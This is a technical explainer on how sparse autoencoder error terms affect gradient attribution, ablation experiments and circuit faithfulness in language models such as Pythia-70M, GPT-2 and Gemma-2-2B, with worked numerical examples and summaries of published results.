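Now f_k has the correct gradient, which is the gradient of the metric at x_out multiplied by v_k. But the fix distorts all upstream gradients. In the obvious code, x_in influenced x_out through both the reconstruction and the error, which together passed on any change in full. Holding the error constant leaves only the route through the reconstruction. An earlier latent therefore gets credit only for effects that pass through the later latents, which is the frozen convention.

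To restore the full gradient, Marks and colleagues add a pass-through gradient. In the backward pass, they overwrite the gradient at x_in with the gradient at x_out:

$$\nabla_{x_{\text{in}}} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x_{\text{out}}} m$$

This is correct because x_out equals x_in in the forward pass, so the original model would have the same gradient at both. Earlier nodes then get the gradient they have in the original model, which corresponds to recomputing the errors.

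The worked example shows all three versions. The early latent has an activation of 1 and contributes (1, 1.5) to the later activation, so ablating it changes the later activation from (4, 2) to (3, 0.5). The second latent at the later site has an activation of 1, and the true effect of the ablation on it is −1. The last column assumes that the code already treats the error at the early latent's own site as a constant.

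| Code at the later site | Estimate for the second later latent | Estimate for the early latent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious code | 0 | −2.5 |
| Stop-gradient only | −1 | −1.75 |
| Stop-gradient and pass-through | −1 | −2.5 |

The obvious code gives the right answer for the early latent but zero for the later one. The stop-gradient alone gives the right answer for the later latent but underestimates the size of the early latent's effect. This second mistake is harder to notice, because an estimate of −1.75 looks normal and a column of zeros doesn't. If the shortfall grows with the number of later sites, early latents will rank too low, and a circuit that includes only the highest-ranked latents will contain too few of them. An implementation that adds the pass-through gradient to the existing one, instead of overwriting it, counts the route through the reconstruction twice and overestimates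 the effect, giving −4.25.

Marks and colleagues also mention a simpler method, which they don't use. Run the model without any SAE in it, backpropagate once to get the gradient with respect to each activation x, and apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_{f_k} m = \nabla_x m \cdot v_k, \qquad \nabla_e m = \nabla_x m$$

Nothing is spliced, so there is no error to freeze, and the result automatically follows the recomputed convention. This makes it a good test of more complicated code. At the clean activations, the spliced model's gradients should match these for every latent at every layer. If they match at the last site but differ more and more at earlier ones, the pass-through is probably missing.

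Gradient estimates agree with the two kinds of ablation only when the model is linear over the change. In the threshold example above, the entry falls from 1.05 to 0.95 and the latent switches off. A gradient taken at 1.05 doesn't capture the switch, so stop-gradient code estimates a change of −0.1, whereas ablation with a frozen error gives −1.05. The averaged gradients that Marks and colleagues use capture more of the curvature, but a single pass can handle only latents that don't depend on one another, so the extra compute grows with the number of steps and the number of successive sites.

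The part of the effect that goes through the later error can also be measured separately. Marks and colleagues give a weight to each connection between two nodes, such as an early latent and a later error. The weight is the effect on the metric of setting the later node to the value it would have after a change in the earlier one, with all nodes in between held constant. In the example, the early latent's connection has a weight of −1 to the first later latent, −0.75 to the second, and −0.75 to the later error. These weights add up to −2.5, and leaving out the one for the error gives the frozen result, −1.75.

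An error is a vector, so computing such a weight naively would take one backward pass per entry, or 2,304 passes in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues need only two. The first pass finds the gradient of the metric with respect to the error. For the second, they hold this gradient fixed, take its dot product with the error, and backpropagate the resulting number to the earlier nodes.

### An experiment with 26 frozen errors

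Li and Subramani use frozen errors on a larger scale. They study circuits, the sets of units inside a model that produce a given behaviour, and ask whether the model uses the same units on every example of a task and whether those units matter only for that task. They mostly study attention heads, MLPs and neurons, but in an appendix they repeat the experiments on Gemma-2-2B with SAE latents as the units.

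They attached a Gemma Scope SAE to the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. For each prompt, they computed every SAE's error on the clean input and held it fixed. The unexplained variance at layer 22 is 0.53, so more than half of the activation's variance there stays at its clean value however the latents in earlier layers change.

The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects (CopyColors), two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and indirect-object identification. In the last task, the model must finish a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the other person's name, Frodo. The model gets every example of this task right.

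To find circuits, they paired each prompt with an altered one that has a different answer. For the names task, the altered prompt swaps the two people. They scored each latent by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by an averaged gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. Only latents whose activations differed between the prompts got a score, about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. The top tenth of these made up that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the latents in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples.

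They report three measures. Reuse is the share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Necessity is the accuracy after ablating a random set of the same size, minus the accuracy after ablating the task's circuit, as a fraction of the unablated accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

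| Gemma-2-2B | SAE latents | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the model | 425,984 | 239,616 |
| Average size of a task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Mean reuse | 17.3% | 9.4% |
| Necessity on addition, CopyColors and the two ARC tasks | 0.57 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 1.03 |
| Mean specificity gap | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| Error terms during ablation | frozen at clean values | none, no SAE in the run |

Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs had 91 to 100% reuse on every task, but a specificity gap of about zero. Latents behaved much like neurons, but their circuits were a tenth of the size. Addition was the main exception, with 41% reuse for latents and 4% for neurons. SAEs four times as wide did not raise reuse on any of the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried them, and a second way of scoring the latents gave broadly similar results.

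On the names task, ablating all 256 latents in the shared circuit left accuracy at 1.00, but ablating each example's own top tenth of latents lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so losing 12 nats divides a probability by about 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents encode the template of the prompt, while the latents that select the indirect object differ from example to example.

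This is plausible because the prompts share sentence patterns but not names, and latents for particular names would rarely turn up in half of the examples. But the two ablations also differ in circuit size and in how their effects are measured. A tenth of 10,700 is 1,070, so each example's own circuit has at least four times as many latents as the shared one. Li and Subramani measure the first ablation by accuracy and the second by log-probability. Accuracy stays at 1.00 as long as the right name remains the most likely token, even if its probability falls considerably.

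The size of the drop is a reason for caution. If the ablated latents only selected which of the two people is the right one, removing them should leave the model undecided between two names, a drop of about 0.7 nats. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would show a drop of only about 12.5 nats. A drop of 12 to 20 nats means that the model no longer gives either name any useful probability, so the ablation must have damaged much more than the selection. Part of the reason may be that the scores estimate the effect of changing a latent to its value on the altered prompt, whereas the ablation sets it to zero. A latent that is strongly active on both prompts can get a modest score even though removing it does a lot of damage. Li and Subramani give no result for a random set of the same size in this second ablation, so it is hard to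 know how much of the damage is specific to the task.

Because the errors are frozen, it is also unclear why accuracy survived the first ablation. The 256 latents may not matter for the answer, or they may matter and the clean errors made up for their absence. After the ablation, every layer still receives the error from a run in which the model computed the right name, so any trace of that name that the SAEs failed to capture is added back at each of the 26 sites. Residual errors do matter in another task: Marks and colleagues found that removing them badly disrupts verb agreement. Whether they contain enough of the answer to preserve it here is unknown, because the circuits consist only of latents and the errors are not scored.

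There is some evidence against the second possibility. Ablating the shared neurons for the names task also causes no loss of accuracy, and that experiment involves no SAE and so no frozen error. Since the model stays accurate without the shared neurons when everything downstream is free to respond, it may well stay accurate without the shared latents too. This evidence is indirect, because the two circuits need not do the same job. Repeating the ablation of the 256 latents with recomputed errors would test the possibility directly. If accuracy stayed at 1.00, the clean errors from later layers could not explain the result. If it fell, the shared latents would be doing more than encoding a template.

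The same issue affects the comparison between latents and neurons. Ablating a neuron can change everything after it, but ablating a latent in this setup affects later layers only through their latents. The difference in necessity between the two is at most a few tenths, and some of it could come from the treatment of the errors. Some of the similarity could too, if latents would have been more necessary with the errors free to change. The random control sets don't resolve this, because Li and Subramani ablate them with the same frozen errors.

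### Checks to run

Before any ablation, the spliced model should reproduce the original logits on the task's prompts, up to rounding. Checking this catches errors in the splicing code, such as an SAE output in the wrong place or an error term stored from a different prompt. It doesn't test the quality of the SAE, since an SAE with random weights would also pass.

An SAE can do badly because of how the model was loaded. SAELens' *Usage Guide*, the manual for a library that trains and runs SAEs, warns that the usual way of loading a model in a companion library rescales or otherwise processes its activations, which may break SAEs trained on the raw ones. If that happened, including the error term would keep the logits correct even though the latents were meaningless. This is one reason to report the unexplained variance at every site on the task's own prompts. The other is that published averages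 come from general text, and a handful of short, similar prompts can give very different numbers. Li and Subramani's range of 0.06 to 0.53 also shows that a single figure for a whole model would mean little.

The third check is to run the ablation under both conventions and report both effects. For recomputed errors, the easiest way is to remove the later SAEs and subtract the latent's contribution at its own site. For frozen errors, the experimenter stores each later error during the clean run and adds it back in the ablated run. The difference between the two effects is the part that passes through the later errors, −0.75 in the worked example. When the difference is close to zero, the choice of convention doesn't matter for that latent on that prompt. When it is large, the recomputed result describes the original model, and any circuit built with frozen errors omits some of the paths that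 carry the effect.

Software defaults can determine how the error term is treated. In the SAELens guide, the first example of ablating a latent attaches an SAE without its error term, so copying that example drops the error. A later section introduces a setting that adds the error back and shows how to set the error to zero. The guide does not explain whether, after an ablation in an earlier layer, the error at a later SAE keeps its clean value or is recomputed from the changed activation. To test this, one can ablate an early latent with a later SAE attached and its error term switched on, then ablate the same latent without the later SAE. If the logits agree, the library recomputes the later error.

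## What dropping the error does to the model's output

Code that leaves out the error term, as the first SAELens example does, changes the model's output before anyone ablates a latent. The loss increase and the KL divergence both measure this change.

### Loss increase and KL divergence

The loss increase, which the Pythia-70M table gave for each site, depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the two distributions in full. If P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and Q(t) is the probability when the model runs on the reconstruction, then

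$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original model's next-token distribution and the one produced with the reconstruction is zero when the two are identical, and it gives the most weight to tokens to which the original model gave high probability. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token is correct. The loss is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.3 × log 4, or 0.42. If the text were sampled from the original model, the average loss increase would equal the KL divergence. On human text the two differ, and KL divergence is the better measure of whether the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

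Neither number shows whether the damage to the output is large for an error of that size, and variance explained is a poor guide to that damage, as the Pythia-70M table showed. Judging that requires a control, and the obvious one is another vector equally far from x.

### A random vector at the same distance

Wes Gurnee ran that control in March 2024, in a LessWrong post called *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. He used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, and a set of residual-stream SAEs by Joseph Bloom with 32 times as many latents as the activation has entries. At one layer at a time, he replaced x with x̂ throughout each of 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about two million tokens in all. For the control, he replaced x with a random vector at the same distance:

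$$x_\epsilon = x + \epsilon u, \qquad \epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

where u is a random direction of length one. The reconstruction did much more damage at every layer. Its average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random vector, and its average loss increase was 2 to 4 times as high.

These SAEs produce reconstructions that are too short, so Gurnee tested whether shrinkage causes the damage. Keeping the direction of x and cutting its length to that of x̂ left the KL divergence at almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the length of x made the result slightly worse. So the damage comes from the direction of the reconstruction, not its length. An exchange in the comments narrowed this conclusion, because the test covers only shrinkage that affects all latents equally. The L1 penalty may suppress some latents more than others, which would change the direction too.

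Errors might also have compounded across tokens, because SAE errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated and random vectors aren't. To check, he replaced the activation at only the 32nd token and measured the KL divergence there and at the next 16 tokens. The divergence fell for both kinds of replacement, but at the 32nd token it was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction as for the control. The same was true at the next token, except at layer 11.

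The results behind these averages vary widely between tokens. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors and compared their KL divergences with the reconstruction's. Many reconstructions had about the same KL divergence as a typical random vector, and many had a far higher one. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at others, so some tokens are consistently hard for these SAEs. He found no obvious pattern among these tokens, and token frequency did not predict the gap. SAEs on the attention outputs of the same model had a smaller gap, with KL divergence from 0.9 to 1.7 times the control's.

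### Whether a random direction is a fair control

Most activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and the model may ignore many of the directions along which they don't vary. For a small change δ to the activation, the KL divergence is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where the matrix F records how sensitive the output is to each direction. Averaging over random directions of length ε in d dimensions gives

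$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big] \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{tr}(F)}{d}$$

The last factor is the average sensitivity over all d directions, including those the model ignores. Gurnee raised the possibility of such directions with a hypothetical space of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. About half of a random vector's squared length would then lie in the ignored dimensions. Almost none of the SAE error's would, because x and x̂ both lie in the occupied part, so a gap of about 2 would appear even if nothing were wrong with the SAE. By the same arithmetic, a gap of 4.5 would require the model to ignore all but about 220 of the 1,000 dimensions. This is a rough guide, because the formula holds only for small changes and SAE errors may not be small enough.

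Several people made similar points in the comments. One thought it more likely that comparing the error with random noise of the same length was unfair than that SAEs were fundamentally broken. Another suggested that the gap might be evidence in favour of SAEs, arguing that later layers read an activation through its dot products with many directions and treat small values as interference. In 768 dimensions, a random vector of length ε typically changes any one of these dot products by about 0.04ε, which the model may filter out. On this account, an error made of missing or misjudged features gets through because it changes a few of the dot products much more. Gurnee replied that nearly every reconstruction should then be much worse than the random vectors, but many of his were not.

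One commenter's partial replication gave mixed results. It used SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, with random vectors matched for cosine similarity with x instead of distance from x. On the attention output of GPT-2's layer 0, the random vectors did more damage than the SAE. That output seems unusually sensitive to noise, and the test didn't cover the residual stream, which Gurnee's main result is about.

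Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a better control. They drew two synthetic activations a₁ and a₂ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved x along the difference between them:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert}$$

This change has the same length as the SAE's error but mostly follows directions along which activations actually vary. A second version, which uses two real activations for a₁ and a₂, gave almost the same results. The subtraction of a₂ matters because earlier work moved x directly towards another activation, in the direction a − x, which also removes part of x. Lee and Heimersheim showed that such steps change the output more than steps along a₁ − a₂.

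Lee and Heimersheim first reproduced the gap between the reconstruction and a plain random vector. With their new controls, most of the gap closed. At layer 6, the control and the reconstruction had nearly the same average KL divergence for SAEs with different numbers of active latents. At other layers the two were generally closer than before, but how close varied considerably, and they leave open whether the control, the SAEs or the layers cause this variation. All of their tests used GPT-2 small.

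SAE errors damage the model's output as much as arbitrary natural changes of the same length do. This is a good answer to the charge that the errors are pathological, but it doesn't reduce the KL divergence of the reconstruction. It also gives little sign that the SAE leaves out what the model doesn't need, as one would hope a good dictionary does.

The same weakness affects a common argument for the latents themselves. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the decoder vectors of latents that were not active in the text. For every type of SAE they tried, this changed the model's output more than moving along plain random directions did, but whether it also had a larger effect than the new control depended on the type of SAE and its sparsity. So an ablation effect larger than that of a random direction is only weak evidence that a latent is special.

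### Benchmarks and several SAEs at once

An average over two million tokens also reveals little about which abilities suffer. Anders and Bloom (2024) recommend using established benchmarks to find out in their post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream on ordinary web text and on Lambada, a benchmark in which the model has to predict one specific next token.

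The SAEs generally did well on prompts no longer than those used in training, though the later layers did worse than the earlier ones. On longer prompts they did poorly, and the earlier layers did worst. Dropping the error on long prompts may therefore degrade the model's output much more than the published averages suggest, and the layers may not rank in the published order.

SAE reconstructions can do less damage when they replace only some tokens' activations. *Line of Sight* (2025) used them to replace the activations of all image tokens in a model that takes both images and text, and accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. However, the text tokens kept their original activations, and attention may already have copied to them some of the image information the model needed.

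Dropping the error harms larger models more than the rise in loss suggests. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier estimate that inserting one SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also measured the effect of using reconstructions at several sites at once, as circuit analysis without error terms would require. They used Llama Scope SAEs with about 131,000 latents, 50 of them active per token, on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B.

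| SAEs inserted | Loss | Loss after adapting the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 9.88 | 2.94 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9.89 | 3.36 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With five SAEs, the model predicts worse than one based only on token frequency. With fifteen, its loss approaches 11.8, the loss from uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The loss is lower with seven than with five, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number. The increase in loss grows much faster than the sum of the increases from the individual SAEs, presumably because each SAE after the first receives distorted activations, which it was not trained on.

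### Training on the model's output

The last column of the table shows one remedy. Chen and colleagues keep the SAEs fixed and add a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices. They train only the corrections, so that the model with the SAEs inserted matches the original model's output. With a single Gemma Scope SAE, this closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap after 15 million tokens of training. The largest percentage gains came on larger models and on SAEs with few active latents.

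A more direct remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) introduced end-to-end SAEs, which minimize the KL divergence between the original output and the output with the reconstruction inserted, instead of the distance between x and x̂. Chen and colleagues compared the approaches on layer 12 of two models, using SAEs with 64 active latents. Each table cell gives the lowest loss level the method reached in their timing comparison.

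| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no SAE | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| SAE trained on reconstruction | 2.60 | above 2.73 |
| End-to-end SAE | 2.57 | 2.67 |
| Reconstruction SAE, model adapted | 2.55 | 2.70 |

On Gemma, end-to-end training removes about a quarter of the gap, and adapting the model removes about 40%. On Llama, end-to-end training is the better method.

End-to-end training is expensive, because every step has to run the language model as well as the SAE. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the training can do without it. He trained SAEs on reconstruction as usual and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

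$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \, D_{KL}\big)$$

where α is reset on every batch so that the two terms have equal size. This cut the loss gap by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but did worse with 20.

Other quick fixes gave similar gains, and the gains didn't add up when Karvonen combined the fixes. One of them, a small linear correction applied to x̂ after the SAE, achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning. This correction receives only the reconstruction, so it can't restore anything the SAE has lost. Some of the damage from dropping the error must therefore come from information that is present in the reconstruction but in a form that the later layers don't use correctly. The success of Chen and colleagues' adapted layers on Gemma Scope supports this, since those layers also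 receive only the reconstruction. The damage that remains after these repairs is a better estimate of what the dictionary has missed, though probably still too high, because the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better dictionary for ablations. Karvonen also scored the SAEs on SAEBench, which tests how useful latents are in practice. Two of its tests ablate selected latents, one to remove a misleading correlation from a classifier and the other to damage the classifier for one concept without damaging the others. Full end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on both than SAEs trained on reconstruction, and worse on feature absorption, despite their similar loss. The short fine-tune improved some scores of the older ReLU SAEs but lowered their score for removing misleading correlations. Its effects on SAEs with a fixed number of active latents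 were smaller and less consistent.

Lee and Heimersheim found that the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues produce reconstructions that are far from x but have little effect on the output. When they moved activations further and further along the error's direction, the output barely changed until the perturbation reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. Two unrelated activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. In a longer post on the same experiments, they suspect that plain end-to-end training lowers the KL divergence by using parts of the space that real activations don't occupy. If that is right, a small KL divergence after dropping the error doesn't show that the reconstruction resembles anything the model normally computes.

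Fine-tuning the SAE on the model's output is worth doing if the error will be dropped, because it takes little compute and leaves the language model unchanged. Adapting the language model gives similar gains, but an ablation then measures a latent's effect on the adapted model, which may use the latent differently. Neither Karvonen nor later SAE designers have eliminated the rise in loss from dropping the error. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) still ranks its new design against older ones by how much inserting the reconstructions raises the loss of GPT-2 small.

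### Ablating a latent after the error is gone

Dropping the error changes the model's activations before the experimenter ablates the latent. Measuring the ablation's effect against the reconstruction run removes the direct effect of dropping the error, as the earlier split showed, but the later layers still process the ablation starting from unusual activations.

This matters because, as Lee and Heimersheim found, the output typically changes very little for short steps away from a real activation and then changes roughly in proportion to the distance. As an invented example, suppose the KL divergence from the original output is zero up to a distance of 10 and then rises by 0.1 per unit. Suppose also that the error has length 12 and the latent's contribution, at right angles to it, has length 9.

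| Run | Distance from x | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Latent off, error held fixed | 9 | 0 |
| Reconstruction alone | 12 | 0.2 |
| Latent off, error dropped | 15 | 0.5 |

Removing the latent seems to do nothing when the error is held fixed, but it adds 0.3 when the error is dropped, because dropping the error has already used up the margin within which the model tolerates changes. Dropping the error therefore makes the latent's effect look larger here, whereas it made the effect look smaller in the earlier threshold example. Knowing how much dropping the error degrades the model's output doesn't let the experimenter predict which will happen.

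*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of SAE latents and found none of the flat regions that surround real activations, where small changes barely affect the output. This result may not apply to x̂, which is a reconstruction of a real activation. If it does, even a small ablation inside the reconstruction could change the output when the same ablation in the original model would not.

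Before ablating latents without the error, the experimenter should run the reconstruction alone on the task's own prompts, at their actual length, and compare the output metric with the original model's. With SAEs at several layers, little of the behaviour will usually be left to ablate, judging by the loss of 9.88 with five SAEs. Chen and colleagues note that circuit researchers such as Marks and colleagues have avoided the problem by keeping the error terms, which makes the circuits harder to interpret.

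## Ablating error terms in sparse feature circuits

Once the error terms are part of a circuit, an experimenter can ablate them and compare the damage with that from ablating latents. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual stream errors did severe damage, but so did removing a few latents while keeping every error term.

### Scoring errors next to latents

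A sparse feature circuit is a set of latents and error terms, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find one, Marks and colleagues splice SAEs into the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and also into Pythia's token embeddings. Each latent at each token position is a candidate node, and each SAE's error term at each position is a candidate error node. They estimate every node's indirect effect on the output metric, average it over the dataset, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

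Latents and errors go through the same formula. Write g for the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, and mark the values from the second prompt with a prime:

$$\mathrm{IE}(f_j) \approx (g \cdot v_j)(f_j' - f_j), \qquad \mathrm{IE}(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e)$$

At the site in the first worked example, latent 1 has an activation of 2.5 and the error is (0.5, 0, 1). Suppose that g is (1, 0, 1), and that on the second prompt latent 1 has an activation of 1.5 and the error is (0.2, 0, −0.5). Latent 1 then scores −1, and the error scores −0.3 − 1.5 = −1.8. With a threshold of 0.5 on the absolute score, both enter the circuit.

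The error's score is the sum of the effects of all its entries, so opposite effects can cancel. If the third entry had risen from 1 to 1.3, the score would be −0.3 + 0.3 = 0 and the error would stay out of the circuit, although later layers use both entries. Two latents with opposite effects would get separate scores, so both could enter the circuit.

Marks and colleagues adapted the sentences for the four tasks from earlier work by Matthew Finlayson and colleagues. Each prompt has a counterpart that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

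| Structure | Example prompt | Verb forms compared |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The parents | is, are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes, like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | do, does |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has, have |

The last two are harder because a noun that differs in number from the subject can come between the subject and its verb. The sentences follow templates, so a given position plays the same role in every prompt. Marks and colleagues treat the same latent at two positions as two nodes.

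### Faithfulness and completeness

A high score shows that a node matters when it alone changes. It doesn't show that the selected nodes are enough to produce the behaviour together. To test that, Marks and colleagues mean-ablate every node outside the circuit C and measure the average metric m(C) on prompts that they did not use to find the circuit. Faithfulness compares the result with two reference runs:

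$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with every node mean-ablated. The means are computed separately for each token position, so the fully ablated model retains information common to all the prompts but none specific to an individual prompt.

If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 3, faithfulness is (3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or about 0.71. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the nodes outside the circuit push the full model away from the correct answer.

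Completeness is the faithfulness of the model without the circuit. To measure it, the experimenter mean-ablates the circuit, leaves everything else running, and applies the same formula to the result. If the metric falls to 0.6 in the example, completeness is 0.1/3.5, or about 0.03. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that the rest of the model can't produce the behaviour without the circuit.

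The two numbers can add up to more or less than 1. In the example they add up to 0.74, because some nodes outside the circuit help the circuit but can do almost nothing alone. If the model had two separate routes to the right verb, each sufficient on its own, a circuit containing one of them could score close to 1 on both measures.

In these tests, removing an error means replacing it with its mean, which disrupts the activation less than setting it to zero. Suppose the error is (0.5, 0, 1) on one prompt and its mean at that position is (0.4, 0, 0.2). Mean ablation changes the activation by (−0.1, 0, −0.8), while setting the error to zero would change it by (−0.5, 0, −1). Mean ablation keeps the part of the error that is the same on every prompt and removes only the part that varies between prompts. The varying part may include information about whether the subject is singular or plural,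 but also about which noun it is.

Marks and colleagues also leave the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different words from those used to find the circuit. The early layers therefore presumably run normally in every condition, with their errors intact, and the results describe only the later two thirds of the model.

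### Results with and without errors

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that explain most of the behaviour | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons that explain half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Circuit nodes to ablate to destroy it, all errors in place | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to destroy it | hundreds | thousands |

The first row includes error nodes. To see how much depends on them, Marks and colleagues plotted faithfulness against circuit size again, once without any error nodes and once without only the attention and MLP errors. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Removing the residual stream errors as well did severe damage and lowered the highest faithfulness that circuits could reach. Adding more latents did not make up for the loss, so the residual errors must contain information about these sentences that later layers depend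 on and the latents don't supply.

Residual errors probably matter more than the other errors partly because a residual reconstruction replaces everything passed forward so far, and because the damage compounds from layer to layer, as it did in Llama. Residual errors also collect what the SAEs at other sites missed. Suppose an MLP's error contains a direction u and its error node is in the circuit, but the next residual SAE has no latent for u. Then u ends up in the residual error, and removing that error also removes u. A circuit without residual errors therefore loses most of what the other errors contributed, even if it includes their nodes.

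The metric compares only two verb forms. A model could lose most of its ability to predict text and still prefer "has" to "have" after a singular subject, so a drop on this easy comparison is a strong sign that the errors matter. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a follow-up on Gemma-2-2B, also found that ablating the residual error nodes destroys agreement across a relative clause, but that restoring a narrow group of later latents repairs it completely.

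In the completeness results, ablating a few of the circuit's nodes eliminates the model's performance even with all errors in place. The errors therefore can't produce the behaviour by themselves, or even together with all the remaining latents. The model needs both the errors and a few specific latents, and each seems to account for most of the behaviour when it is the one ablated. Similarly, in the threshold example, the credit went to the latent or the error depending on which was removed first. In such cases, the percentage of agreement due to the error term has no single value.

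People can interpret only some of the nodes in these circuits. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues picked a threshold that kept the number of nodes small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, both with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start and end of the clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form. The error nodes have no such description, so Marks and colleagues could label them only by their position or by the group of latents they appeared with.

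### The size of an error node

An error node is a vector of 512 numbers in Pythia, while a latent is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unfair to compare error nodes with neurons, which is partly why they plot the curves without errors. The size difference affects both the node counts and the effect of an ablation.

Suppose that a Pythia circuit of 100 nodes contains 10 error nodes. It then keeps 90 latent activations and 5,120 entries of error vectors, more than the 1,500 neurons it seems to improve on. In Gemma-2-2B, where residual errors have 2,304 entries, 20 error nodes would hold 46,080 numbers, close to the 50,000 neurons in the table. These error counts are hypothetical, but they show that a few error nodes could erase the sparse feature circuits' apparent size advantage.

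The share of variance is a better guide to the effects than the number of entries. On Pythia's residual stream after layer 3, an average of 68 latents are active and together explain 96% of the variance, or about 1.4% each. The error accounts for the remaining 4%, about as much as three average latents. After layer 1, the error accounts for 15% and each of the 54 active latents for about 1.6%, so the error accounts for as much as nine or ten latents. This conversion is rough because latents with overlapping decoder vectors don't contribute separate shares of the variance. Still, it suggests that ablating one error should do several times as much damage as ablating one typical latent, even if the error contains nothing special.

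A fair control would remove a random set of active latents with the same total variance as the error, at the same sites and positions. Li and Subramani do something similar for whole circuits, using random control sets that match the circuit in size and component type. If removing the error does more damage than removing the random latents, the error contains more task-relevant information than its variance would predict. Comparing the error with the few most important latents would be biased against the error, because the experimenter selected those latents for their effect but has to ablate the error as a whole.

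The paired sentences allow another control, which doesn't depend on size. The experimenter replaces each error with the error from a different prompt of the same structure, whose subject has the same grammatical number in one run and the opposite number in the other. If the model still chooses the right verb in the first run and switches to the wrong one in the second, the error carries the number of the subject. If it fails in both, the error may matter because of which noun it came from, or because the rest of the activation doesn't work with an error from another sentence.

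The scores that Marks and colleagues use to select nodes already provide half of this second control, since they estimate the effect of swapping in the error from the prompt whose subject has the opposite number. The two prompts differ in nothing else, so an error node with a large average score varies with the subject's number in a way that affects the output. The size objection is much more serious for the faithfulness curves, where mean ablation removes everything in the error that differs between prompts.

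### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also ablated latents in a practical setting, with a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations to tell from a short biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession. They then found the classifier's circuit and interpreted each latent in it by hand, using the texts that activated it most and its direct effect on the output. They set the latents they judged unrelated to profession to zero, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma.

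They tested the result on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table below, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the answers don't depend on gender.

| | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
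| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
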